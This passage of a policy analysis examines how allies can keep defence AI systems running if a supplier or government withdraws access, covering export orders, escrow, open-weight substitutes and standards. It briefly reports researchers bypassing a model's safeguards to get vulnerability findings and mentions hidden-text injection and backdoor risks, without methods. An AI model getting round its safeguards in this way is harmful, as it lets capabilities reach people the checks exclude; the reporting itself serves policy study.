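| A supplier's own decision: a company changes its terms, products or customers | After the notice period, if the contract has one | Whatever the contract guarantees |

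In the best-known remote shutdown, Russian troops stole tractors and harvesters in 2022 from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of them to Chechnya, then found that the machines had been locked remotely, CNN reported. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government service for commercial satellite images. That September, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

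C has to prepare for these losses separately. If A's servers were shut down remotely, C could still use the weights on its own computers, but they can't replace A's live detections. A might also ask its partners to delete what they have already received. If that included models trained on A's recordings, the other partners would have to delete the common model and train again on the remaining 2,000 recordings. The partners should therefore agree before training that a country that leaves can stop contributing but can't recall finished models.

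### What the F-35 depends on

The F-35, an American fighter that Britain, Australia, Italy, Norway and many other allies fly, is probably the best-documented case of allies relying on another country's software. In March 2025, while the United States was suspending aid to Ukraine, European politicians asked whether Washington could disable the aircraft with a hidden "kill switch". Nobody has published evidence of one. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and Switzerland's defence ministry also denied that anyone could block its jets remotely. Buyers can't fully confirm this themselves because the United States has kept the source code from its partners.

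A kill switch would also be a strange thing to build, because an adversary who found it could use it against American squadrons, and one use would ruin the export market. Washington hardly needs one, since it can ground a foreign fleet slowly by more ordinary means. Washington controls the release of new software. Most operators draw spare parts from a shared pool that the Americans manage, and their maintenance records pass through a computer system from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The aircraft also needs mission data files, which help it recognise radars and other threats in a region. Britain and Australia prepare theirs in a joint laboratory on an American air force base in Florida.

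A country that lost all of this support could still fly its aircraft the next day. Its crews would gradually run short of parts and would have to work from an old list of radars. How long the fleet would remain useful is not public, but it would depend a good deal on how many spares the country had stored.

The dependence is mutual. British companies make about 15% of each F-35 by value. When Britain suspended some arms export licences for Israel in September 2024, it exempted parts for the shared pool, arguing that it could not keep them from Israel without disrupting the whole fleet. Sharing parts made it harder to cut off one member. A shared model might protect C in a similar way, provided A's own aircraft use the same version and update service.

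Partners have had some success restricting the data their aircraft send back. In 2017 Norway's defence ministry confirmed that its F-35s automatically reported to Lockheed Martin after flights, and said that countries needed a filter for sensitive information. The following year the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth about $26 million for a system that lets partners review and block messages. Engineers use the reports to predict faults, which is harder when messages are blocked. C could set up a similar filter for the classifier that removes the date and position from each error report but keeps the sound the model misclassified, if C is willing to release it.

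### An American rule against switching off

The United States worries about its own suppliers too. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, national security agencies must use contracts "or other means" to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval.

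The rule restricts what a company is able to do, so it is much stricter than a promise. A company that promises never to switch a model off but keeps the administrator password can still switch it off. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid a vendor from replacing a hosted model overnight without telling users.

Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it. Breaking Defense reported that the memorandum allows such a waiver for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, which the National Security Agency was using. Agencies must also speed up their adoption of models from several vendors, so that losing one vendor does less damage.

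*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of Council on Foreign Relations commentaries by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, traces these provisions to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and when Anthropic would not drop the limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, distinguishes who controls a deployed system from what it may lawfully do. The clause covers only control. Horowitz, the former AUKUS official, asks how the United States benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology, which is a fair question because the rule is meant to keep good systems available.

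### The dispute over Claude Mythos

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, allies discovered how little control they had over the same kind of system. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two models that share one underlying model. It released Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cyber security programme.

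At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order made no exception for allies. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. One European reaction, in the headline of Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026), was "wake-up call".

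The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in resuming sales, but if its account is right, the order denied British and Estonian users a capability they could get from a Chinese model.

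Such an order can affect much of a joint programme. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, warned that companies might have to control automated calls to a restricted model from internal tools and agents, as well as "deemed exports", which occur when a foreign national gets access to controlled technology without anything leaving the country. An officer from B who works in A's data centre could therefore lose access to the agent while a colleague from A kept it.

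Washington restored access in stages, with American organisations first. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco, had kept a preview version throughout, while ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, had not. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions.

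The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had also added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to an older model. Because of these changes, a foreign ministry that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have had to test it again.

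Not everyone regained access to Mythos 5. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with Washington on access for foreign members of Glasswing. A few days later, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described European allies who were frustrated at having to wait for the model, although Britain and a few others had been able to evaluate it early. On 10 September, an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026), three months after selected partners had received it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

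The American government had a reasonable motive, since a model that finds security flaws better than most specialists could do serious harm. A three-week delay is a small drawback if the safeguards really have failed. But attackers don't wait for allies to get access. Stanciuc notes that Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test. An ally without Mythos has to assume that its own systems contain similar weaknesses and that somebody else may find them first.

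### Could allies write the same clause?

If Estonia put NSPM-11's clause into a contract with an American AI company, the clause would usefully stop the company from withdrawing for its own reasons. But it would not have helped on 12 June, when the company was obeying the US government. The US government is both the customer and the export authority in its own contracts, while Estonia would only be the customer.

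An ally that wants full protection would have to run the weights on its own computers, hold the keys, and remove any licence check or remote administrator. An isolated national cloud provides part of this, though it still needs the company's updates. The ally would also need the American government to commit to keeping licences for delivered copies valid for a fixed period.

If A, B and C all adopted the clause unchanged, they would obstruct one another. A can stop releasing the keys to its recordings, and the three can jointly stop a compromised agent. Both powers can disable a system that another country depends on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes this worse by extending the American rule from companies and adversaries to any entity, "commercial or otherwise". On that reading, Britain could not keep the power to withdraw its sonobuoy algorithms from American aircraft.

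A more workable version would apply to each country's own network. Nobody outside C could stop or change the copy on C's aircraft. A could still withhold its data and refuse a new version of the agent for itself. In an emergency, A could ask C to stop the agent, but C's officers would give the command.

### National systems or shared ones

The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues for European control in a brief published in November. It wants European allies to be able to use AI, including advanced models, in defence without the United States, and to build "an entire European AI ecosystem". Besides the risk of a shutdown, it is concerned that American systems could keep running but change in ways their European users would not have chosen. Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons from America would continue to follow principles the allies had agreed on together, but American policy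 then moved towards speed and away from regulation.

The events of June support the argument. A supplier is also most likely to withdraw when the two governments disagree about a war, which is when losing the system would harm the user most. A European alternative would be useful even if nobody switched to it, because the US government would gain less from denying access.

Shared systems are cheaper and usually work better. If a classifier costs €60 million to build and maintain, three countries would each pay €60 million for their own or €20 million for a shared one. With separate classifiers, one of them would also have to train its own on 500 recordings instead of 8,000. A general language model costs far more, and only a few countries could consider paying for their own.

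Separate systems can also fail to work together. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that NATO's advantage will come from integrating AI across the alliance's common digital networks. The GLOBSEC US Foundation sees "unmanaged decoupling" of NATO and EU efforts as the greatest risk to readiness, and is less concerned that their approaches differ. That seems right, since two countries can run different models without trouble if both accept the same file formats and labels.

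Most allies are too small to have a fully national system, so they must choose which foreign suppliers to depend on. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* discusses who will provide and maintain the alliance's software, and on what terms. The US government would like the whole alliance to use American standards and software. A small ally that chose a French or German supplier instead would face the same questions, because an election or export law in that country could also interrupt supply.

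A country can make much of the choice between controlling its own copy of a model and relying on a partner's one task at a time. C should control a copy of anything its crews need within the first hours of a crisis, even if that copy is worse. The classifier is small, so keeping a copy of it is cheap. For finding flaws in its networks, C gains more from the best model it can get, because flaws it fixes in peacetime stay fixed if access ends. Europe as a whole has a stronger reason than C to build its own advanced model, since it could spread the cost over many countries.

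### Counting the days lost

Even without a political dispute, a system that relies on many outside services fails more often than any of them. Suppose B's agent needs A's key server, a hosted language model and a connection between the countries. Each is available 99% of the time, and they fail independently. The agent works only when all three do:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 97.0%

A single service at 99% is unavailable for 3.65 days a year. The agent is unavailable for about 10.8.

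Even a mediocre backup reduces downtime considerably. If each of the three services is down 1% of the time and has a separate fallback that works 90% of the time, a service and its fallback are both down only 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% of the time. The whole chain is then available for 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the year and loses about 1.1 days.

This arithmetic covers broken cables and software faults, but not a decision by A to withdraw, which could end all three services at once, along with any fallbacks in A's territory. Fable 5 was off for about 18 days in June, which alone would reduce a year's availability to 95%. Partners should therefore plan for withdrawal by asking which services they would lose together and how long they could manage without them.

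### Local copies

C already holds the weights of the common model, but to keep the classifier running it also needs the sound-processing settings, the exact software libraries, spare hardware and somebody who knows how to install it all. C should check for anything that expires, such as certificates, and for licence checks, since some programs will not start unless they can reach the vendor's licence server.

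Some of the programme's safeguards could allow one partner to shut down another's agents remotely. For example, the agent stops if it has not received a fresh list of permitted versions within twelve hours. If only A can sign that list, A can stop every agent in C by not signing a new one. C should have the authority to sign a list for its own network. This would make it harder for A to stop a compromised agent in C, so the officers who can order a stop need to be easy to reach.

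A local copy also becomes less reliable as conditions change. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief from a Washington think tank, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use for this reason. C could test its copy every month on new recordings from the straits and decide beforehand what drop in accuracy should lead to retraining. To retrain it, C would need its own training computer, which is affordable for a small classifier, and engineers who have already used that computer.

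### Escrow

The British Ministry of Defence's AI directive already requires officials to consider foreign export controls, so that the ministry can "maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI". CSIS points out that the ministry's right to see weights and training data depends on the supplier's cooperation. It therefore recommends escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the weights, training data and settings and releases them only under agreed conditions, such as the supplier failing or refusing access. Contracts would also set minimum notice periods, name a successor, and give the ministry "step-in rights", the right to take over the work itself.

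For C, the most valuable deposit would be A's and B's training recordings, which it needs to rebuild the model and has never held. A would only agree if C could not open them early. One solution is to encrypt the deposit and divide the key so that any two of the three countries can reconstruct it. Take the key to be 7, and hide it on a straight line that rises by 3 at each step:

key = 7; A's share = 7 + 3 = 10; B's share = 7 + 6 = 13; C's share = 7 + 9 = 16

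If A withdraws, B and C can compare 13 and 16, see that the line rises by 3 at each step, and go back two steps from 13 to reach the key, 7. C alone has the number 16 but doesn't know the slope, so the key could be any number. Real systems use very large numbers and the same wrap-around arithmetic as secure aggregation.

B and C could also open the deposit while A is still a loyal partner. To prevent that, the countries could give a fourth share to a neutral escrow agent and require three of the four shares to open it. B and C would then have to convince the agent that A had left.

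The deposit must be outside A's territory, and A's export licence must cover its release from the beginning. Otherwise an order like that of 12 June could forbid the agent to hand it over. Each deposit also adds a copy that could be stolen. Somebody needs to rebuild the model from the deposit once a year, because missing files otherwise tend to go unnoticed until they are needed.

Escrow is less promising for the language model behind the agent, because a company whose business depends on keeping its weights secret will probably not deposit them in a foreign country. Hardware is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, so six GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, though serving thousands of users would take many more.

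### Models that can replace one another

The partners could instead design the agent so they can replace its language model. CSIS recommends that suppliers provide export tools, common programming interfaces and enough documentation to run a system elsewhere. For the sonobuoy agent, the partners would keep the search tools, access rules and report forms outside the model. Engineers would still have to adjust the instructions for each model and repeat the safety tests, since two models can react very differently to the same hidden text in a report.

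A second American model does not reliably protect an ally from an American order. Washington restricted Anthropic's advanced models and, in June, also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A second model would have helped under the Anthropic order, which left the company's older models available, but an ally can't count on the next order being so narrow.

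Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the most dependable substitute because nobody can recall the copies. Many of the strongest are Chinese, including the Kimi family. When Anthropic checked the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, also produced that demonstration, so the task was too easy to measure how far open models trail on harder work. The partners would have to measure the gap on the agent's own tasks and repeat the test whenever a better open model appears.

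An intelligence agency will hesitate to put a Chinese model on a secret network because no test can rule out a backdoor. An open-weight model from an allied country is an easier choice, even if it is somewhat weaker, because an agent that searches records and drafts reports probably doesn't need the best model. If the model is American, Washington could still keep later versions from allies, so the model would protect them against a withdrawal better over a year or two than over ten.

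### Practising without the partner

The partners will not know whether any of this works until they try it. They could begin with an announced test in harbour, in which C closes its connections to A for a morning. Later tests would come without warning and last two or three days. C would measure how long its staff took to switch over, which tasks they could no longer do, and how many submarines they missed.

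Suppose C replays 40 old detections during the test. The usual system finds 36 and the local fallback finds 31. If the five extra misses are spread over many types of vessel, C may decide to accept the loss. If all five are the quiet submarines known to use its straits, C has a good reason to ask A again for a waiver on those recordings while relations are still friendly.

Some of the exercise should take place without AI. Analysts who have relied on the classifier for five years may no longer be able to tell a trawler from a submarine by ear, and a country can only rebuild that skill through training. B's older analysts still have it and could teach C's.

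A also needs practice working without its partners. It owns the computers, but B's analysts supply the most detailed labels and C supplies the recordings from shallow water. A's crews might notice nothing a month after losing these, but after two years they would probably notice the loss in C's straits.

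## Agreements, laws and technical standards

The spare keys, escrow deposits and emergency telephone calls in the hypothetical programme work only if governments A, B and C have all agreed to them and can respond when one government breaks the agreement. Four kinds of rule could bind the three governments.

| Layer | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on classified information | Governments, and through national law their officials and contractors | Prosecution at home; the other country stops sharing |
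| Programme agreement | The ministries that sign it | Talks, then loss of money, data or a place in the programme |
| Export controls | Companies, agencies and individuals who send or pass on controlled items | Fines, prison and refusal of future licences |
| Standards and accreditation | Anyone who wants to connect to a given network | The network's owner refuses the connection |

A duty to warn B about a fault in version 5 would normally be part of the programme agreement, but no court is likely to enforce that agreement. Export controls carry the heaviest penalties, but they do not cover whether a model works.

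### Agreements on classified information

Governments rarely send secrets abroad until both sides have agreed how to protect them. NATO's members agreed on such rules in a 1997 information security treaty. Each promised to protect marked information, keep its classification, use it only for NATO purposes, and obtain the originator's consent before passing it to anyone outside the alliance. NATO makes separate arrangements with non-member countries. It concluded one with Moldova on 19 November 2026, and describes it as a framework to help protect the exchange of classified information (NATO, 2026). Such a framework allows the two sides to share information but does not oblige them to.

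Governments enforce protections for shared information mainly through national criminal law. In Britain, for example, an official who makes a damaging disclosure of confidential information received from another state commits an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989. If an analyst in country B leaks country A's recordings, B can prosecute the analyst, but if B's government misuses them, A can realistically only complain and share less in future.

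These agreements suit documents better than models. The 1997 treaty protects information marked as classified, but model weights have no marking unless an engineer adds one. The limit on purpose is also very loose. B could train a second model on A's recordings for a use A never considered and still claim to be serving the alliance. The United States has a similar problem within its own government. In March 2026, its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) issued guidance on using AI with classified and other sensitive information. ISOO's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026) acknowledges that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write the guidance and risk policies for it.

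A, B and C should therefore state in writing that weights, model updates and test results count as information under their security agreement, and that A's recordings may be used to train only the models the programme names. This takes a paragraph or two and needs no new technology.

### Programme agreements

A programme agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding between defence ministries, sets out who pays, who owns the results, who may use them and how a member leaves. Signatories can disagree about whether it is legally binding. Britain and Australia generally treat such memoranda as political commitments, while the United States has treated many of its defence memoranda as binding international agreements. The American memoranda commonly require the parties to settle disputes only by consultation, without going to a court or tribunal.

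This matters less because partners need one another's money, data and spare parts, though that need has less effect when one partner, such as A, depends on the others much less than they depend on it.

The UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine, published on 24 August 2026, sets out an AI partnership but "does not create legally binding obligations". The partnership includes jointly developed models, secure routes for data and computing, and joint assurance. The two countries promise "trusted safeguards" on data, intellectual property and export controls, in line with national legislation, and may extend the results to other allies by mutual agreement.

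If a British laboratory mishandled Ukrainian battlefield data, Ukraine could not rely on the declaration for a remedy and would have to look to British law, a contract, or another agreement between the two countries. The declaration mentions two such agreements, the 100-Year Partnership Agreement and an agreement on security cooperation. It also does not define the safeguards it promises, so nobody could say with confidence whether Britain had provided them.

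There is a decent argument for starting this way, since Ukraine is at war and a binding treaty on AI could take years. The declaration gives priority to practical cooperation already under way and says that further arrangements will follow "within the next few months". The danger is that Ukraine will share data before those arrangements are in place. It can't take back what British models have already learned, so its bargaining position weakens with every dataset it hands over. A short binding agreement on retention, onward transfer and incidents would have been enough for a pilot, and the harder questions of ownership could have waited.

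### Export controls and the AUKUS exemption

A country may need permission to receive a weapon or the software that runs it, even if it has a perfect record of protecting secrets. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military software and technical data as well as hardware, so the weights of a submarine classifier could need a licence even if they were unclassified. Each deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The recipient also needs American approval before passing the item to someone else or changing its use. If country A had the same rules, country C could not lend the classifier to a neighbouring navy without A's consent, even if C had paid a third of the cost.

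In August 2024 the US State Department published an exemption for AUKUS, section 126.7 of the ITAR, which took effect that September. It allows many transfers among the United States, Britain and Australia without a licence. As first published, it had these main conditions:

- The sender and the recipient are both authorised users, which for British and Australian organisations means enrolling through their governments.
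- The item goes to, or stays within, the territory of the three countries.
- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The parties keep records of the transfer.

Classified items must also meet the usual security rules. A lawyer checking an updated sonobuoy algorithm would first read the list of excluded items, then ask where the computers are. If a joint team trained the model on a rented server in Singapore, it could not use the exemption for that transfer.

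Britain issued a matching open licence. Australia removed its permit requirement for most transfers to Britain and the United States, and in the same law created new offences for passing controlled technology to other foreigners. The arrangement therefore makes cooperation easier among the three countries but somewhat harder with others. If AUKUS invited Japan into a project, Japanese engineers would still need American licences, and their Australian colleagues would have to be careful about what they showed them.

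The exemption is also an American rule that Washington can amend. Congress required it by statute, so the allies can rely on it more than on an ordinary licence, but they have no vote on which items are excluded. The order that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 was also issued under export controls, and it made no exception for AUKUS.

### When NATO's Digital Strategy becomes mandatory

NATO's Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 sets the direction for the alliance's data, networks and AI until 2035. NATO's own bodies "shall strive" to meet its objectives, and member countries are "advised and strongly encouraged" to follow them in their own activities. The strategy becomes mandatory once a country joins a federated network for NATO-led operations or for high-level political and military consultation. In such a network, each country runs its own part and connects it to the others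 under common rules.

Suppose country C's navy labels files in its own format. In peacetime, NATO can only encourage it to change. If C joins a federated network for a NATO operation, it has to comply from the start, when its engineers have the least time to convert the files. The strategy partly deals with this by also requiring forces assigned to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, or expected to contribute to his defence plans, to use systems that meet the agreed interoperability standards on a set timetable, so those forces have to start preparing well before a crisis.

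The principles that become mandatory are fairly general. They include zero trust, standard labels and access controls, secure supply chains for software and hardware, and cyber security testing. They do not set a maximum error rate for a classifier or require a country to disclose what data it trained a model on. For AI, the strategy calls for wider and faster use, "with consideration for" NATO's principles of responsible use.

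The strategy doesn't specify a penalty either. The obvious one is to refuse to connect the country's systems, which works well against a country that has little to contribute. But if C controls the straits that the operation depends on, NATO's commanders will be under great pressure to connect its systems and fix the problems later. The rules don't apply to the three countries' own programme unless they connect it to a NATO network.

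### Accreditation and conformity assessment

A security authority has to accredit a system before it handles classified information on a NATO or national network. The authority looks at the equipment, room, users, connections and highest classification involved in a particular installation, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Approval usually lasts for a limited period and comes with conditions. If B installs the classifier on its aircraft and on an office network at headquarters, it may need two approvals for identical software.

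Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the legal requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and cyber security, before putting it on the market. Providers can assess many of these systems themselves, but an outside body must assess others. A system that passes carries the CE mark and can be sold throughout the EU.

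| | Accreditation for a classified network | EU conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined | One installation and its surroundings | A product, wherever the buyer uses it |
| Who decides | A security authority that answers for the network | The provider, or an outside assessment body |
| How far it extends | That network, until the approval expires or the system changes | The whole EU market, until a substantial change |

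Officials from the two fields can easily misunderstand each other, because in EU product law "accreditation" means approving the organisations that carry out assessments.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion is narrower than people often assume. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used, with or without modification, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This applies whether a ministry or a private company does the work. The article also excludes systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes.

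The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If C is an EU member, the Act does not cover a classifier that only its navy uses. If C's police start using the same classifier to look for smugglers' boats, the Act applies to that use, although it would not necessarily count as high-risk. A company that sells one general model to hospitals and armies keeps its duties under the Act for the civilian version. The exclusion does not exempt anyone from other laws, such as privacy or export rules.

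A CE mark would help B a little, since the provider must keep technical documentation that B could ask for. But B's security authority would still have to examine the installation, and the mark would not cover A's secret recordings or the straits.

Both procedures are too slow for frequent updates. If A sends four versions a year and B's authority takes four months to approve each, B will never fly the current version. The Digital Strategy accepts existing accreditation processes need to adapt. One practical change would be to approve the aircraft, network and test procedure once, then admit each new version that passes the agreed tests. A new sensor, a new tool for the agent or a new country on the network would still require a full review.

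### What the United States has ordered for itself

NSPM-11, the American memorandum of June 2026, orders several documents that could become a model for allies. The White House set deadlines of 90 days (3 September) for some and 120 days (3 October) for others. The memorandum also prohibits suppliers from having the ability to disable military AI.

| Order | Due | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| A policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Agencies must issue it; the memorandum doesn't say that it must be public |
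| An update to the directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | The same |
| A classified annex | 3 September | None |
| A plan for computing power, including an AI test range | 3 September | Not required |
| Baseline AI security practices, as part of a joint strategy | 3 October | After White House review |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | 3 October | After review, "where appropriate" |
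| Exchanges of data and models | 3 October | Agencies only have to start them |

No public version of any of these documents seems to have appeared by early December, and there is no public sign that the exchanges have opened. The agencies may still have met some deadlines, because the baseline practices and test methods were due to White House officials, not the public, by 3 October, and some of the test methods will probably stay secret.

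The Committee on National Security Systems must help write the governance policy. A second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, sets out how the committee works and what the NSA's director does as national manager for national security systems. It also requires the cyber security of these systems to match or exceed that of other federal systems. Unlike AUKUS, American agencies therefore have a body that can make advice mandatory.

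The exchanges serve American agencies and are not a way for allies to swap models. The memorandum calls for them to cover tasks common to "the national security enterprise", which it defines as the Department of War, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role. A different order directs the State Department to develop a strategy for engaging allies and sharing findings about threatening foreign AI. That order has no deadline and does not cover sharing American models.

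Still, the exchanges will probably affect allies. If American agencies settle on one format for test reports and model records, Britain and Australia will find it easier to copy the format than to negotiate another. But because the test methods are secret, a British team whose algorithm failed an American test might not be cleared to learn what the test was. In Nguyen and Horowitz's pair of commentaries, Nguyen describes AI as a technology that the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Most allies are even more dependent, so they have at least as much reason to want good test methods. An unclassified core of methods that all the partners can use would be worth some loss of secrecy.

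### ETSI, NIST and NATO standards

A joint programme could save time by adopting an existing standard. The European standards body ETSI and the American institute NIST have done the most relevant work on AI security, and their approaches differ.

| | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST's control overlays for AI | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 13 principles for securing AI, from design to disposal | Selections from NIST's large catalogue of security controls, adapted to particular uses of AI | Standards for labels and data exchange; principles of responsible use |
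| Status | European Standard, announced in January 2026 | Concept paper in August 2025; outline of the first overlay in January 2026 | No public standard specifically for AI security |
| Force | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Guidance unless an authority adopts it | Depends on the standard, the country and the network |

ETSI's standard grew out of a British code of practice from January 2025. Because it is a European Standard, national standards bodies have to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but nobody has to follow it. Several of its requirements would suit A, B and C. It requires developers to document their data and models, publish hashes so that recipients can check what they receive, and treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. It also covers what happens to data and models when an owner transfers them or takes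 them out of service, which many security checklists leave out.

Its requirements are so general that two honest companies could both claim to have tested a model for poisoning after doing very different amounts of work. It also assumes that the developer, operator and user are separate, while in a joint programme one government may be all three and have another government's secrets in its training data.

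Each of NIST's overlays selects controls that American agencies already use, and changes and explains them for a particular situation. The planned set covers generative AI, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The sonobuoy classifier would need the overlay for predictive models, and the agent that drafts reports would need the one for single agents. An auditor can check a specific control ("B reviews the agent's permissions every month") more easily than a principle. The overlays could also become compulsory for American military systems, because the Committee on National Security Systems already bases its rules on the same catalogue of controls. An ally might reasonably hesitate to base its own approvals on a list that Washington can revise alone.

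In February 2023, NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it intended to finish by the end of that year. NATO does not appear to have published a binding alliance standard for AI security since then.

For now, the three countries could use ETSI's principles as a common checklist, and NIST's controls where they need requirements an auditor can test. They would have to add their own rules for secret training data, national waivers and withdrawal, since standards written for commercial products leave these out. It seems better to finish this short set of rules than to wait for a complete NATO standard.

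### Research that isn't classified yet

Many techniques used in military models begin as open research. A doctoral student at a university in B might invent a better way to recognise faint propeller sounds two years before anyone thinks of classifying it. At that stage, an agreement on classified information doesn't apply, and export controls may not either.

NATO (2026) says that allies approved its first Research Security Policy on 4 December 2026 to protect the alliance's science and technology work and preserve its technological advantage. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO enacts first research security policy to counter foreign interference risks* (2026), the policy covers unauthorised access, foreign interference, unwanted transfer of knowledge and misappropriation. It also recognises the freedom of research and aims to keep international collaboration open.

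The policy applies to NATO's own network of research bodies and "respects the prerogatives" of national policies. A university in B with no NATO project would follow B's rules, which might be stricter or barely exist. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, made up of legislators from member countries, plans to work on national policies. This division of work is sensible, but it could leave a gap in whichever country has done least. A, B and C can close that gap for their own programme by making research security a condition of every grant, with rules on who may see early results and when someone must decide whether to classify them.

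### Whose tests count?

C would like to save money by relying on B's tests of version 5. At present, each country's authority has to make its own judgment and is not obliged to accept another authority's evidence.

Suppose the common tests take eight weeks and each of the three countries needs two more for its own network. Three separate approvals take 3 × (8 + 2) = 30 weeks of work. If one country does the common tests for everybody, the total is 8 + (3 × 2) = 14 weeks. With four versions a year, this saves 64 weeks of work, and country C can spend some of that time on recordings from its straits.

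The United States already has testing agreements with allies that could help. Stanley-Lockman (2021) examined existing defence science agreements in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and concluded that cooperation on testing was important but neglected. The study listed bilateral test agreements with 11 countries, including Britain, Australia, France and Germany, and a joint one among the Five Eyes. Under these agreements a country can pay to use another's test site, or send staff to work there, without setting up a joint budget.

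C refuses to send its recordings abroad, but under this arrangement it could charge A to run version 5 against them in C's own laboratory. A would get a result from unfamiliar waters, which Stanley-Lockman considers one of the main benefits of testing abroad. The study favours such paid testing because it is quicker than setting up joint test centres, which could be technically better but need shared funding and political coordination.

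The main obstacle to mutual recognition is that a test of a deep-learning model is valid only for the conditions tested. A good score in one ally's deep ocean is weak evidence of how the model will perform in another's straits. Governments are also reluctant to rely on outside certificates for their most sensitive systems. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, more than 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for ordinary IT products, but they may refuse when the product will protect classified information.

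Duplicate tests also have some value. If the three countries' laboratories worked independently and each had a 90% chance of finding a particular fault, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single laboratory. Real laboratories share methods and blind spots, so the true difference is smaller. The partners could get much of the benefit by accepting one another's evidence while each keeps a small secret test of its own.

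Japan and South Korea were missing from the 2021 list, and Stanley-Lockman found the Indo-Pacific poorly represented in these agreements generally. Australia would therefore need new arrangements to train and test models with them, as RAND's Geidel has proposed.

### Labels, deadlines, audits and exits

A model-labelling rule would require every set of weights to carry a label stating its version, permitted recipients, source restrictions and the conditions for releasing its answers. Existing NATO label formats could probably hold most of this information. The main obstacle is originator control, because there is no accepted measurement for proving to the owner of a restricted recording that it had too little influence on the model to matter. Officials therefore have to agree before training on what evidence would justify a looser label, because an owner has little reason to compromise afterwards.

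Deadlines for reporting incidents are easier to write. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many companies to give an early warning of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. The directive does not apply to public bodies that work in defence, but the partners could adopt the same stages for the written reports that follow the first telephone call, so that the victim can admit how little it knows at first.

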